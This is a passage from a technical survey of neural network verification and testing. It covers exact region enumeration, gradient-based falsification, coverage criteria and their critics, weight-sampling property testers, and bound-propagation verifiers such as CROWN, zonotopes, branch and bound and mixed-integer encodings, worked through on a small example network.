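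For l layers of w ReLUs, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to wˡ, which is polynomial for a fixed depth. In practice, most ReLUs do not change state along a line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On an ACAS Xu network, they varied the distance to an intruder approaching head-on. The exact result contained a stretch of "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left", and the points they sampled for comparison missed it.

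They also checked integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a classification by averaging the network's slopes along a line from a blank image to the real one. Users normally approximate that average from samples, and on three image classifiers the usual approximation was off by 25 to 45 percent. Researchers still count pieces along lines to study how networks behave. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts them exactly for networks with 160 to 384 ReLUs.

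Sotoudeh and Thakur's work on symbolic representations does the same for flat two-dimensional slices of the input space, cutting them into polygons. For ACAS Xu, a slice can hold the speeds and headings fixed and vary the intruder's position. The method then takes seconds to find every position that leads to a given piece of advice. The resulting map includes a band behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn, toward the intruder. Checking a line or a plane cannot prove a property over all five inputs, but any fault found on one is real.

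### Following a single path

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids path explosion by analysing only the path that one chosen image takes. Its system, DeepCheck, runs a classifier of handwritten digits on the image and records how each neuron depends on the 784 pixels, which gives an affine formula for each label's score. Multiplying each pixel's coefficient in the winning label's formula by the pixel's value gives a measure of the pixel's importance without a solver.

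The same path can also be used to find an attack. DeepCheck fixes all pixels except one and uses the Z3 solver to look for a value of that pixel that preserves the activation pattern but changes the label. With one pixel free, every condition on the path is an inequality in a single number, so the path condition is an interval. For one image of a 3, turning one pixel black changed the label to 8. That pixel ranked 21st in importance, so trying pixels in that order would reach it on the 21st try, compared with the 346th in a scan from the top left corner.

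DeepCheck found at least one such pixel in each of the ten images tested, and 47 in one of them. When two pixels could change at once, the four most important pixels included a successful pair for nine of the ten images. The network was small (784 inputs, then layers of ten neurons), and ten images is a small sample. A failed search would also prove little. DeepCheck needs little computation because it looks only for attacks that keep the original activation pattern, but a slightly larger change to the image may cross into a region where the label is different.

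### Where listing the regions still works

Enumeration has become much faster since the experiment with 38 ReLUs. Yarbrough and colleagues start from one region and cross each of its faces into the neighbouring regions. They do this layer by layer. Each region of the first layer contains its own set of smaller regions, which a processor can list without consulting the others. They compared their software, Hyperlyve, with two other exact tools, RPM and Relucent (by Gaines and Bi), on a 64-core machine with a limit of one hour per run:

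| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander control | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 78 s |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940 s |

Each count covers only a bounded set of inputs, and a network's size alone does not predict it. The lunar lander network and the house-price network have the same number of ReLUs and inputs. The lunar lander network has only 734 regions in the tested set, while Gaines and Bi stopped at 8 million regions on the house-price network.

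Yarbrough and colleagues list regions to prove that a controlled system settles down, for instance that a robot arm returns to rest. The proof needs a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every possible motion. They train a ReLU network to be that function. The network is affine on each region, so checking the region's corners is enough to show that it is positive there. Its slope is also constant on each region, so the equations of motion are the only nonlinear part of the check that the function decreases.

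Exploring each activation pattern separately can be faster than verifying the whole input set at once. For a robot arm with two joints, Hyperlyve confirmed a valid Lyapunov function in 143 seconds, while two leading general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both reached the one-hour limit on a GPU. For epidemic models with seven to ten connected populations, Hyperlyve took just over 3 seconds, and the other two again ran out of time. Vibecheck was faster on one system, the Lorenz equations, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7. The Lyapunov networks were small, with 16 to 48 ReLUs. On invalid functions, all three tools often found a first counterexample in about 2 seconds, but Hyperlyve went on to find one in every faulty region. It found 221 counterexamples to an early candidate for the Lorenz equations, and all of them were used as training data for the next attempt.

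Exact enumeration suits small networks with few inputs, especially in control, where a user may want an answer for every region. It is mostly impractical for image networks. Bak and colleagues ran their software on perception networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, and it succeeded only when the allowed change to the image was small enough. They consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such systems.

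Even when the regions are few enough to list, enumeration can be wasteful because it visits every path no matter how far the outputs are from violating the property. One ACAS Xu property requires a certain score to stay below 1,500, and on one of the networks that score never reaches 1. Bak and colleagues took 10 seconds to confirm this by enumeration, while Neurify, a verifier that works with rough bounds, took 0.1 seconds. For the same property on another network, enumeration took 408 seconds and Neurify took 22.

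## How are failures found without covering every region?

A single counterexample disproves a property, so a search for failures only needs to reach one faulty region. In the example network, y exceeds 3.5 only near the corner (1, 1), in small parts of regions 1011 and 1111. Random inputs seldom land there, but a search that follows the function's slope upward gets there from more than a third of the square.

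### Following the gradient

The gradient of y gives the rate at which y changes with each input. Within one activation region it is constant, because it consists of the coefficients in the region's formula. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method of falsification, works as follows:

1. Choose an objective that is positive exactly when the property fails. For "y is at most 3.5" this is y − 3.5. For local robustness it is the highest score among the other labels minus the original label's score.
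2. Run the network on a starting input and compute the gradient of the objective, which takes one extra pass backwards through the layers.
3. Move the input in the direction of the gradient. A common variant uses only the sign of each entry, so that every coordinate moves by the same amount.
4. If the new input lies outside the allowed set, project it back to the nearest allowed input. For a box, this means cutting off each coordinate at its limit.
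5. Repeat until the objective is positive or the steps run out. In the second case, restart from another random input.

The method climbs here, and "descent" refers to the equivalent version that lowers an objective. With a step of 0.3 times the gradient, a search from (0.2, 0.6) goes like this:

| Input | Pattern | y | Gradient | Next input before projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 1001 | 0.8 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.9) |
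| (0.5, 0.9) | 1011 | 2.2 | (3, 3) | (1.4, 1.8) |
| (1, 1) | 1011 | 4 | | |

The third input is a counterexample, and the search visited only two of the nine regions.

From other starting points, the search gets stuck. In regions 0000, 0100 and 1100, which make up about 47 percent of the square, c and d are both inactive, so y and its gradient are both zero and the search cannot move. The search can also get stuck at the edge of the square. At (0.8, −0.5), in region 1110, the formula y = 4x1 − 2 gives the gradient (4, 0), and one projected step leads to (1, −0.5), where y = 2. The gradient still points to the right, but x1 is at its limit and x2 does not appear in the formula. Every start in regions 1110 and 0110, another 16 percent of the square, ends with y = 2.

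The remaining 37.5 percent of starting points lead to a counterexample within five steps. Ten random starts therefore have a 99 percent chance of finding one, using at most 110 forward and backward passes through the network in total. Testing 110 random inputs would find one only about 38 percent of the time. For the true property "y is at most 5", the same search reaches y = 4 and stops, which neither proves nor disproves the property.

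### Failures found in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 included a tool that does little more than this. SuperSimple, which its developer wrote as a baseline, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property by computing bounds on the output. If both attempts fail, it answers "unknown". Ladner and colleagues list these counts for the competition's main track:

| Tool | Method | Benchmarks entered | Failures reported | Properties reported as true |
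|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bounds, with splitting into cases | 24 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | PGD, then bounds | 17 | 1,007 | 544 |
| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 11 | 355 | 204 |

SuperSimple, running without a GPU, reported 85 percent as many failures as the best tool but only 27 percent as many proofs. It also reported more failures than NeuralSAT (998) and NNV (963), two much more elaborate verifiers. Most of the failures found in these benchmarks were therefore easy to find, and proving the true properties was the harder part of the competition. There may be more failures that nobody found, since α,β-CROWN did not correctly answer 209 of the 3,373 problems.

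SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It spreads test points over the input set with a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer gaps than random sampling, and then searches around the points with the most extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it finds satisfies the property, it reports that the property holds. That range is an under-approximation, so the tool's 204 verdicts of this kind are guesses rather than proofs, as its developer acknowledges.

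### Coverage criteria

Gradient methods need a property to test, but software testers often have to judge whether a set of tests is thorough before anyone has found a fault. They do this by measuring coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) give the reasoning for measuring coverage in neural networks too: tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour should leave fewer faults undetected.

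Statement coverage does not help, because almost any input runs all the code that evaluates a network. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose value exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues ran 5,000 texts through the language model Llama-2 and measured 97 percent coverage with a threshold of 0.25, but 37 percent with 0.75.

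In the example network with a threshold of zero, the single test (0.8, 0.4) activates all four neurons. Neuron coverage is then 100 percent, but y is only 2 and the tester has not found the failure. Later criteria set more demanding goals. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare several of them:

- k-multisection coverage divides the range of values that each neuron takes on the training data into k sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If a ranges from 0 to 2 and k is 4, the test (0.2, 0.6) reaches the second section, because a = 0.8.
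- Boundary coverage counts values outside the training range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it.
- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on some test.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many more coverage goals, some of which count whole layers or paths. Meeting these goals does not guarantee that a test hits a fault. Even a test in each of the example's nine regions could miss the failing corner.

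### Criteria based on pairs of neurons

For the most critical software, avionics guidance uses a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "(P or Q) and R", four tests are enough, with P, Q and R set to true-false-true, false-false-true, false-true-true and false-true-false. From each test to the next, exactly one condition changes (first P, then Q, then R), and the outcome changes with it.

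Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the idea by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their sign-sign criterion covers a pair of neurons in adjacent layers when two tests meet three requirements. The earlier neuron changes state, every other neuron in its layer keeps its state, and the later neuron changes state. In the example network, four tests cover all four pairs:

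| First test | Second test | Patterns | Pair covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.9) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0110, 1100 | a and c |
| (0.5, −0.9) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0110, 1111 | a and d |
| (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.6) | 1111, 1001 | b and c |
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.6) | 1100, 1001 | b and d |

Sun and colleagues add criteria for changes in a neuron's value that don't change its state. In value-sign coverage, values in the earlier layer change enough to flip a later neuron, but no neuron in the earlier layer flips. In sign-value coverage, one earlier neuron flips, and the later neuron's value changes by a set amount without the neuron flipping.

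The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of patterns. An ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 ReLUs, has only 12,500 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, so covering them all is manageable. But the four tests above never raise y beyond 2, so full sign-sign coverage also misses the failure.

### Solving for the next test

Random inputs may leave some of these goals uncovered. Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", computes inputs for them:

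1. Run a test and record its activation pattern.
2. Pick a condition that no test has met yet, such as "c is active".
3. Keep the earlier layers in their recorded states, which turns the condition into a linear inequality on the inputs.
4. Use linear programming to find the nearest allowed input that meets it.
5. Run that input, update the coverage and repeat. If no such input exists, try another starting test or another condition.

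Suppose the aim is to activate every neuron in the example, starting from (0.2, 0.6). The solver requires each pre-activation to be at least 0.1, which keeps the solution away from the borders. It measures distance by the largest change in either coordinate.

| Test | Pattern | y | Next condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 1001 | 0.8 | c active |
| (0.35, 0.75) | 1011 | 1.3 | b active |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1111 | 1.4 | none left |

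For the first condition, a stays active and b inactive, so c's pre-activation is x1 + x2 − 1. Increasing each coordinate by 0.15 raises it from −0.2 to 0.1. The loop reaches full neuron coverage in three tests without y exceeding 1.4. If the solver had instead maximised y in the second test's region, it would have returned (1, 1).

Choosing the nearest input makes more sense in a search for adversarial examples, inputs that differ very slightly from a correctly classified input but get a different label. Sun and colleagues use linear programming for small and medium-sized networks. For larger networks, they use gradient search with the uncovered condition as the objective.

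### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Critics soon questioned whether coverage was finding the faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reported that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space such criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse there. A method that looks for adversarial inputs will therefore find faults whether or not coverage guides it.

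Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to two known attack algorithms to push them toward higher neuron coverage. In most configurations, tests with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, had less natural inputs and were more biased toward particular output labels. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust.

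In their October 2026 study, Ren and colleagues separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of adding more tests. They started with 5,000 texts that a language model handled correctly and made two more sets of the same size. One had small changes that didn't affect the model's answer, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had similar changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage were a good indicator of errors, adding the second set should have raised it much more than adding the first.

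On average, the harmful changes raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. In GPT-type models, for example, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with the harmful ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester decide which set contains errors. Using coverage to guide test generation produced only about 3 to 5 percent more adversarial examples.

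Coverage criteria did better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared sets of real texts with sets of many slightly altered copies of a few texts. The criteria ranked the sets by diversity as expected in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text generation.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, defend coverage as a concept but reject some of the ways researchers evaluate it. A test set of only unusual cases can reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary behaviour untested. They also object that most studies consider only adversarial examples and leave out developers' mistakes, such as errors in the model's code or poor training settings. They recommend judging a coverage criterion by whether it helps expose a range of real or deliberately inserted faults.

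An experiment with 101 mutants, which are versions of an image classifier with artificial faults, illustrates the difficulty of ranking test sets. The original test set exposed 44 mutants. A second set, with small changes that did not alter the original classifier's answers, exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that such a set is not always weaker, as earlier work had assumed it must be.

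They mainly criticize NLC, a 2023 criterion that measures how widely the neurons' values in each layer vary together. Adding tests can lower the NLC score. If a neuron has the values 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, but two more tests with values 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 percent below the highest. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

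These replies support using coverage to spot gaps or a lack of variety in a test set, but not the original expectation that a higher score means fewer undetected faults. For a property with a clear numerical objective, the evidence favours a gradient attack.

### Sampling the weights instead of the inputs

Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, avoid a full search with an algorithm that reads a small random sample of the network's weights. In theoretical computer science, "property testing" means distinguishing objects that have a property from those that are far from having it.

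Their basic network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, one layer of m ReLUs, weights between −1 and 1, and no biases. It answers 1 if its final weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Deciding exactly whether it answers 0 on every input is NP-hard. The tester only has to give the right verdict, with a probability of at least 2/3, in two cases:

- It accepts a network that answers 0 on every input.
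- It rejects a network that is (ε, δ)-far from doing so. This means that even after changing any fraction ε of the weights in each layer, the network would still answer 1 on more than a fraction δ of all inputs.

A network between these cases can be accepted or rejected, so an accepted network may still give an answer other than 0 on a few inputs.

The tester picks some input nodes and ReLUs at random, reads the weights that connect them and checks every possible input to this small network, with an adjusted bias at the output. This works because a network that is far from always answering 0 must have an input with a large final sum, on the order of εnm, and a random sample of the network is likely to preserve a value that large. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that this method recognises as far from always answering 0, but for which testing random inputs would take a number of trials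 exponential in n to find one that gives 1.

The number of weights the algorithm reads does not depend on the size of the network. It grows in proportion to ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶, where λ is the failure probability. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1/3, that expression is about 12 million, before any constant factor. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights and biases, so the algorithm can read fewer weights than the network has only when the network is much larger.

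The result also depends on measuring δ over uniformly random inputs. If the inputs follow an unknown distribution, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n. If the tester must never reject a correct network, the number grows with m instead. The advantage of this stricter tester is that it rejects only after finding an input on which the network outputs 1.

Czumaj and Sohler extend the method to several outputs and any fixed number of hidden layers. With ℓ hidden layers of equal width and one output, the number of queries grows as 1/ε^(8ℓ), apart from logarithmic factors. For two hidden layers and ε = 0.1, this factor is 10¹⁶.

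## How do verifiers prove a property without visiting every region?

Most current verifiers compute a bound on the output that holds across many regions at once and divide the problem only where the bound is too loose. In the example network, this method proves that y is at most 5 by checking two cases instead of nine regions.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, gives every neuron a range and computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before. Since x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, their sum and difference lie between −2 and 2. The rest follows:

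| Neuron | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| b | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| c | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| d | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The output y = 2c + d is therefore at most 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. The true maximum is 4, so this bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. Interval arithmetic does not account for the connection between a and b. To reach c = 3, both would have to equal 2 at the same input, but a is 2 only at (1, 1) and b is 2 only at (1, −1).

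All four pre-activation ranges include both negative and positive values, so all four neurons are unstable. A stable neuron would cause no difficulty, because it would either always pass on its pre-activation or always output zero.

### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps a formula for each neuron instead of just two numbers. If an unstable neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u, its value is never above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

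ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Its value is also never below zero, which gives a lower line. The verifier replaces each ReLU by these two lines and works back from the output to the inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe this back-substitution as it works in CROWN, a widely used bounding method. For the example:

1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper lines for the first layer are a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.
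2. Adding them bounds the pre-activation of c: a + b − 1 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. Interval arithmetic gave 3, but here the x2 terms cancel. The lower limit is still −1.
3. The pre-activation of d is a − b. The upper limit uses the upper line for a and the lower line for b, because b has a negative coefficient. The range is again −2 to 2.
4. The upper lines for the second layer are c ≤ (2/3)(a + b) and d ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1.
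5. Substituting these into y = 2c + d gives y ≤ (11/6)a + (5/6)b + 1.
6. Substituting the lines for a and b gives y ≤ (4/3)x1 + (1/2)x2 + 11/3.

The last formula is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 5.5. This is much better than 8 but still above 5. The calculation multiplies matrices one layer at a time, so it runs efficiently on GPUs.

### Zonotopes

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes as forms of abstract interpretation, a general method that replaces sets of values with simpler sets containing them. A zonotope represents each neuron's value as an affine formula in shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x1 and x2 can serve as the first two symbols.

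Each unstable ReLU adds a symbol for the error in its approximation. The value of a lies between (x1 + x2)/2 and (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, so the zonotope stores

a = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e1/2,

where e1 is the new symbol. The formula for b has x1 − x2 in place of x1 + x2, and its own symbol e2. Repeating the step for c and d adds e3 and e4, and the output becomes

y = 1.5 + x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.75e1 + 0.25e2 + e3 + 0.5e4.

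The coefficients of the symbols add up to 4, so y lies between −2.5 and 5.5. The upper limit happens to match the linear bound. The lower limit is looser than the 0 that interval arithmetic gives, because the zonotope allows negative values for a, which a ReLU cannot produce.

Because the symbols are shared, errors can cancel when two neurons depend on the same inputs. The verifier also propagates the zonotope through the network in a single forward pass. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes two tools that use zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT.

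### The convex relaxation barrier

A linear program can use all the lines at once. It constrains each unstable neuron's output to be at least zero, at least z, and at most the upper line. These three inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph between l and u.

In the example, this slower calculation also gives 5.5. The values x1 = x2 = 1, a = 2, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1.5 satisfy every inequality. The real network has b = 0 at this input, but the triangle for b allows any value from 0 to 1 there.

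A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately can tighten its bounds only up to a limit called the "convex relaxation barrier", however well it optimises them. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trace the name to earlier work on this limit by Salman and colleagues. A verifier can get past the barrier by using inequalities that connect several neurons, by using semidefinite programming (a more powerful but much slower kind of optimisation), or by splitting the problem into cases.

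Wang and colleagues compared these options on image classifiers. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, linear bounds alone proved robustness for 15.8 percent of the images. PRIMA, which relates several neurons at a time, proved it for 59.8 percent, in an average of 42 seconds per image. Linear bounds with splitting proved it for 72.7 percent, in 7 seconds per image. No method could have exceeded 73.2 percent, because an attack could change the network's classification of the remaining images. On another MNIST network, a semidefinite method proved robustness for 43.4 percent of the images and took more than 20 hours per image, while linear bounds with splitting proved it for 70.5 percent in about 21 seconds per image.

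### Splitting on a neuron

Branch and bound starts by computing a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes such a verifier's working list, where each subproblem consists of part of the input set and the neuron states fixed so far.

Suppose the verifier splits the example on the state of b.

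If b is inactive, then b = 0 and d's pre-activation is a. Since a is never negative, d = a. The pre-activation of c is a − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so c ≤ a/2. Together these give y ≤ 2a ≤ x1 + x2 + 2, which is at most 4.

If b is active, then b = x1 − x2 exactly. The ranges for c and d still hold, because they are valid for the whole square. Substituting x1 − x2 for b in (11/6)a + (5/6)b + 1 gives y ≤ (7/4)x1 + (1/12)x2 + 17/6, which is at most about 4.67.

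Both bounds are below 5, so the property is true. The verifier never needs to determine the states of a, c and d. The choice of neuron matters, as the same calculation for each possible split shows:

| Split on | Bound when inactive | Bound when active | Is y ≤ 5 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5.5 | no |
| b | 4 | 4.67 | yes |
| c | 2 | 5.5 | no |
| d | 4 | 5 | yes, with no margin |

If the verifier split on a first, it would still have to split the active half on b, giving three final subproblems instead of two. In a larger network, a poor first split can force the verifier to do the same work in both halves.

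Proving a tighter property also takes more splits. Proving that y is at most 4, its exact maximum, takes four subproblems: b inactive; b active with a inactive; a and b active with c inactive; and a, b and c all active. The property "y is at most 3.5" is false, so no amount of splitting can prove it. However, the linear bound is largest at (1, 1), the known counterexample, so running the network there disproves the property.

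If the verifier splits every unstable neuron, each remaining subproblem is affine and the bound can be exact. Completeness relies on this exactness, but k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ subproblems. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers therefore recompute bounds after splitting to slow the growth of the search tree. These bounds often end the search early, but they do not remove the exponential worst case.

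### Choosing the neuron

The point (1, 1), where the linear bound is largest, shows why b is a better choice than a. The pre-activation of a is 2 there, at the end of its range, so the upper line is exact. The pre-activation of b is 0, where the upper line gives 1 instead of the true value 0. This error enters the output with coefficient 5/6, so removing it lowers the bound by 5/6, from 5.5 to 4.67.

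A common rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses those estimates only to make a shortlist. It then computes the bounds that result from each split on the shortlist and chooses the best split.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend this trial to two successive splits. They do so only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems. One of their scores counts how many neurons become stable in each half. If the counts are p and q, the score is

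pq/(p + q + 1).

A split that stabilises nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores about 2.3. Balanced splits score higher because the verifier has to finish both halves. In the example, splitting on a scores the same as splitting on b, since either split stabilises only d, and only in the inactive half. A score based on the bounds themselves would be higher for b.

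Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in two verifiers. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combining lookahead with BaBSR raised the number of problems solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235. The gains on digit classifiers were small, and in one case the number solved fell from 298 to 295. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead cut average times by about 15 to 24 percent on true properties that needed splitting, but raised the total solved only from 411 to 413.

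The extra trials are worthwhile mainly on hard problems. With them, one easy problem took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, and a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the input set directly. In the example, halving the range of x2 gives bounds of about 4.89 where x2 is positive and 3.56 where it is negative, which also proves the property. Zhang and colleagues note that input splitting should be used for ACAS Xu instead of neuron splitting, because the system has only five inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

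Splitting one input at a time can miss a simple relationship between inputs. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) demonstrates this with a network that computes the larger of x and y as x + ReLU(y − x), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output is never above 1, but the linear bound is 1.5. Repeatedly halving the range of x and keeping the half next to 1 brings the bound closer to 1 but never down to it, because the box always contains points on both sides of the line x = y. After ten halvings, the bound is still about 1.001.

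A single split along that line solves the problem, because the output is x on the side where the ReLU is inactive and y on the side where it is active. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, finds such lines from the formulas it has already computed for unstable neurons. It rotates the coordinates so that the line becomes an ordinary limit on one coordinate, then bounds the network again. When a neuron's upper and lower formulas differ, the tool may need a third subproblem for the region between the two lines.

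In 93.53 percent of the ACAS Xu cases, DCut used fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which splits one input at a time. In one case, DCut finished with 64 verified subproblems and ReluVal with 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 percent of cases, because it solves linear programs to find the limits of each new piece. These programs involve only the inputs and the earlier cuts, not the whole network, but they still take more computation than interval calculations.

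### Exact encodings

Instead of starting with an approximation, a verifier can translate the network exactly and pass it to a general solver. One approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the method behind MathSAT and Z3. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues introduced with the ACAS Xu properties, adapts the simplex method for linear programming. It works as follows:

1. Treat each neuron's pre-activation and value as two separate variables.
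2. Find numbers that satisfy all the linear equations and inequalities, ignoring the ReLUs for the moment.
3. If some pair violates the ReLU rule, change one of the two numbers and restore the linear equations.
4. If the same pair keeps needing repair, split into an active case and an inactive case.

For example, the solver might start by giving b a pre-activation of 0 and a value of 1, then correct the value to 0. Such corrections can settle many neurons without splitting.

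The other approach is mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables limited to whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable q, equal to 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. For b, the constraints are:

- b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x1 − x2
- b ≤ 2q
- b ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − q)

The second line makes b zero when q = 0, and the third makes b equal to x1 − x2 when q = 1. If q may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two inequalities gives 2b ≤ x1 − x2 + 2, which is the upper line from before. The triangle relaxation is therefore the mixed-integer problem without the requirement that q be a whole number.

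Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, splitting on the binary variables. They can also tighten the ranges inside the network. The largest pre-activation of c is really 1, not 2. If a solver finds this exact limit before bounding y, the linear bound on y falls from 5.5 to 4.5, which is enough for a proof.

### Fewer binary variables

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) showed that some neurons in the last hidden layer need no binary variable. The output y = 2c + d has positive weights on c and d, so a solver minimising y makes both as small as possible. The constraints "at least zero" and "at least the pre-activation" then force the correct ReLU values. When maximising y, the solver would push c and d above their correct values without binary variables. A negative weight reverses the two cases. Computing both the minimum and the maximum therefore takes half as many binary variables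 for this layer in total.

Earlier layers do not benefit directly, because their values appear in the constraints on later neurons. Xu and colleagues work around this by treating each layer in turn as the last one when computing its ranges. Their verifier, LayerABS, starts with linear bounds, then encodes only the last two layers exactly. It encodes the whole network only if that fails.

They tested it on 100 digits with a network of six layers of 100 neurons. Linear bounds proved 32 cases, and the exact encoding of two layers proved another 49. The full encoding settled only two more, and the other 17 timed out at 2,000 seconds. On the same problems, Marabou timed out on 58 cases and β-CROWN, a GPU verifier that splits neurons, on 49. So exact solvers can do better than GPU-based splitting on small fully connected networks.

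Most of that advantage did not come from removing binary variables. With the standard encoding, LayerABS also timed out on 17 cases. When Xu and colleagues compared the encodings without any approximation, the new one reduced average solving time by 10.0 to 34.4 percent excluding timeouts, and by 1.8 to 23.5 percent including them.

### Optimised slopes and split constraints

Linear bounds work better when the verifier adjusts them to the property. The lower line for an unstable neuron can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. In the example, a − (x1 + x2)/2 equals half the absolute value of x1 + x2, so it is never negative. A lower line with slope 0 or 1 for the neuron's output a gives a lower bound of −1 on this expression. With slope 1/2, the terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.

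The *Fast and Complete* verifier adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent. Every allowed slope gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop optimising at any time. Adjusting the slopes does not improve the bound of 5.5 on y, because the final formula for that bound uses only upper lines.

The second adjustment concerns the conditions that splitting adds. Suppose b is active. Substituting b = x1 − x2 bounds the pre-activation of d by

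1 − x1/2 + 3x2/2.

Over the whole square, this upper bound reaches 3 at (−1, 1). That point is outside the subproblem because b is inactive there, but basic linear bounds cannot exclude it. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the term β(x1 − x2), where β ≥ 0. The term is never negative when b is active, so the sum is still a valid upper bound for the subproblem. With β = 1, the bound becomes 1 + x1/2 + x2/2, which is at most 2 over the square.

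The multipliers can also show that a subproblem contains no inputs. If a and b are inactive, the pre-activation of c is always −1, so c cannot be active. In a subproblem that requires all three conditions, the method adds −β to the upper bound. The bound falls without limit as β grows, which proves that the subproblem is empty. Without this mechanism, a verifier based on linear bounds needs a separate linear program to rule out such combinations and be complete.

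β-CROWN can adjust the slopes and multipliers for all the intermediate ranges together. It can therefore give better bounds than a linear program whose ranges were fixed in advance, although it has no guarantee of finding the best settings.

### Cutting planes

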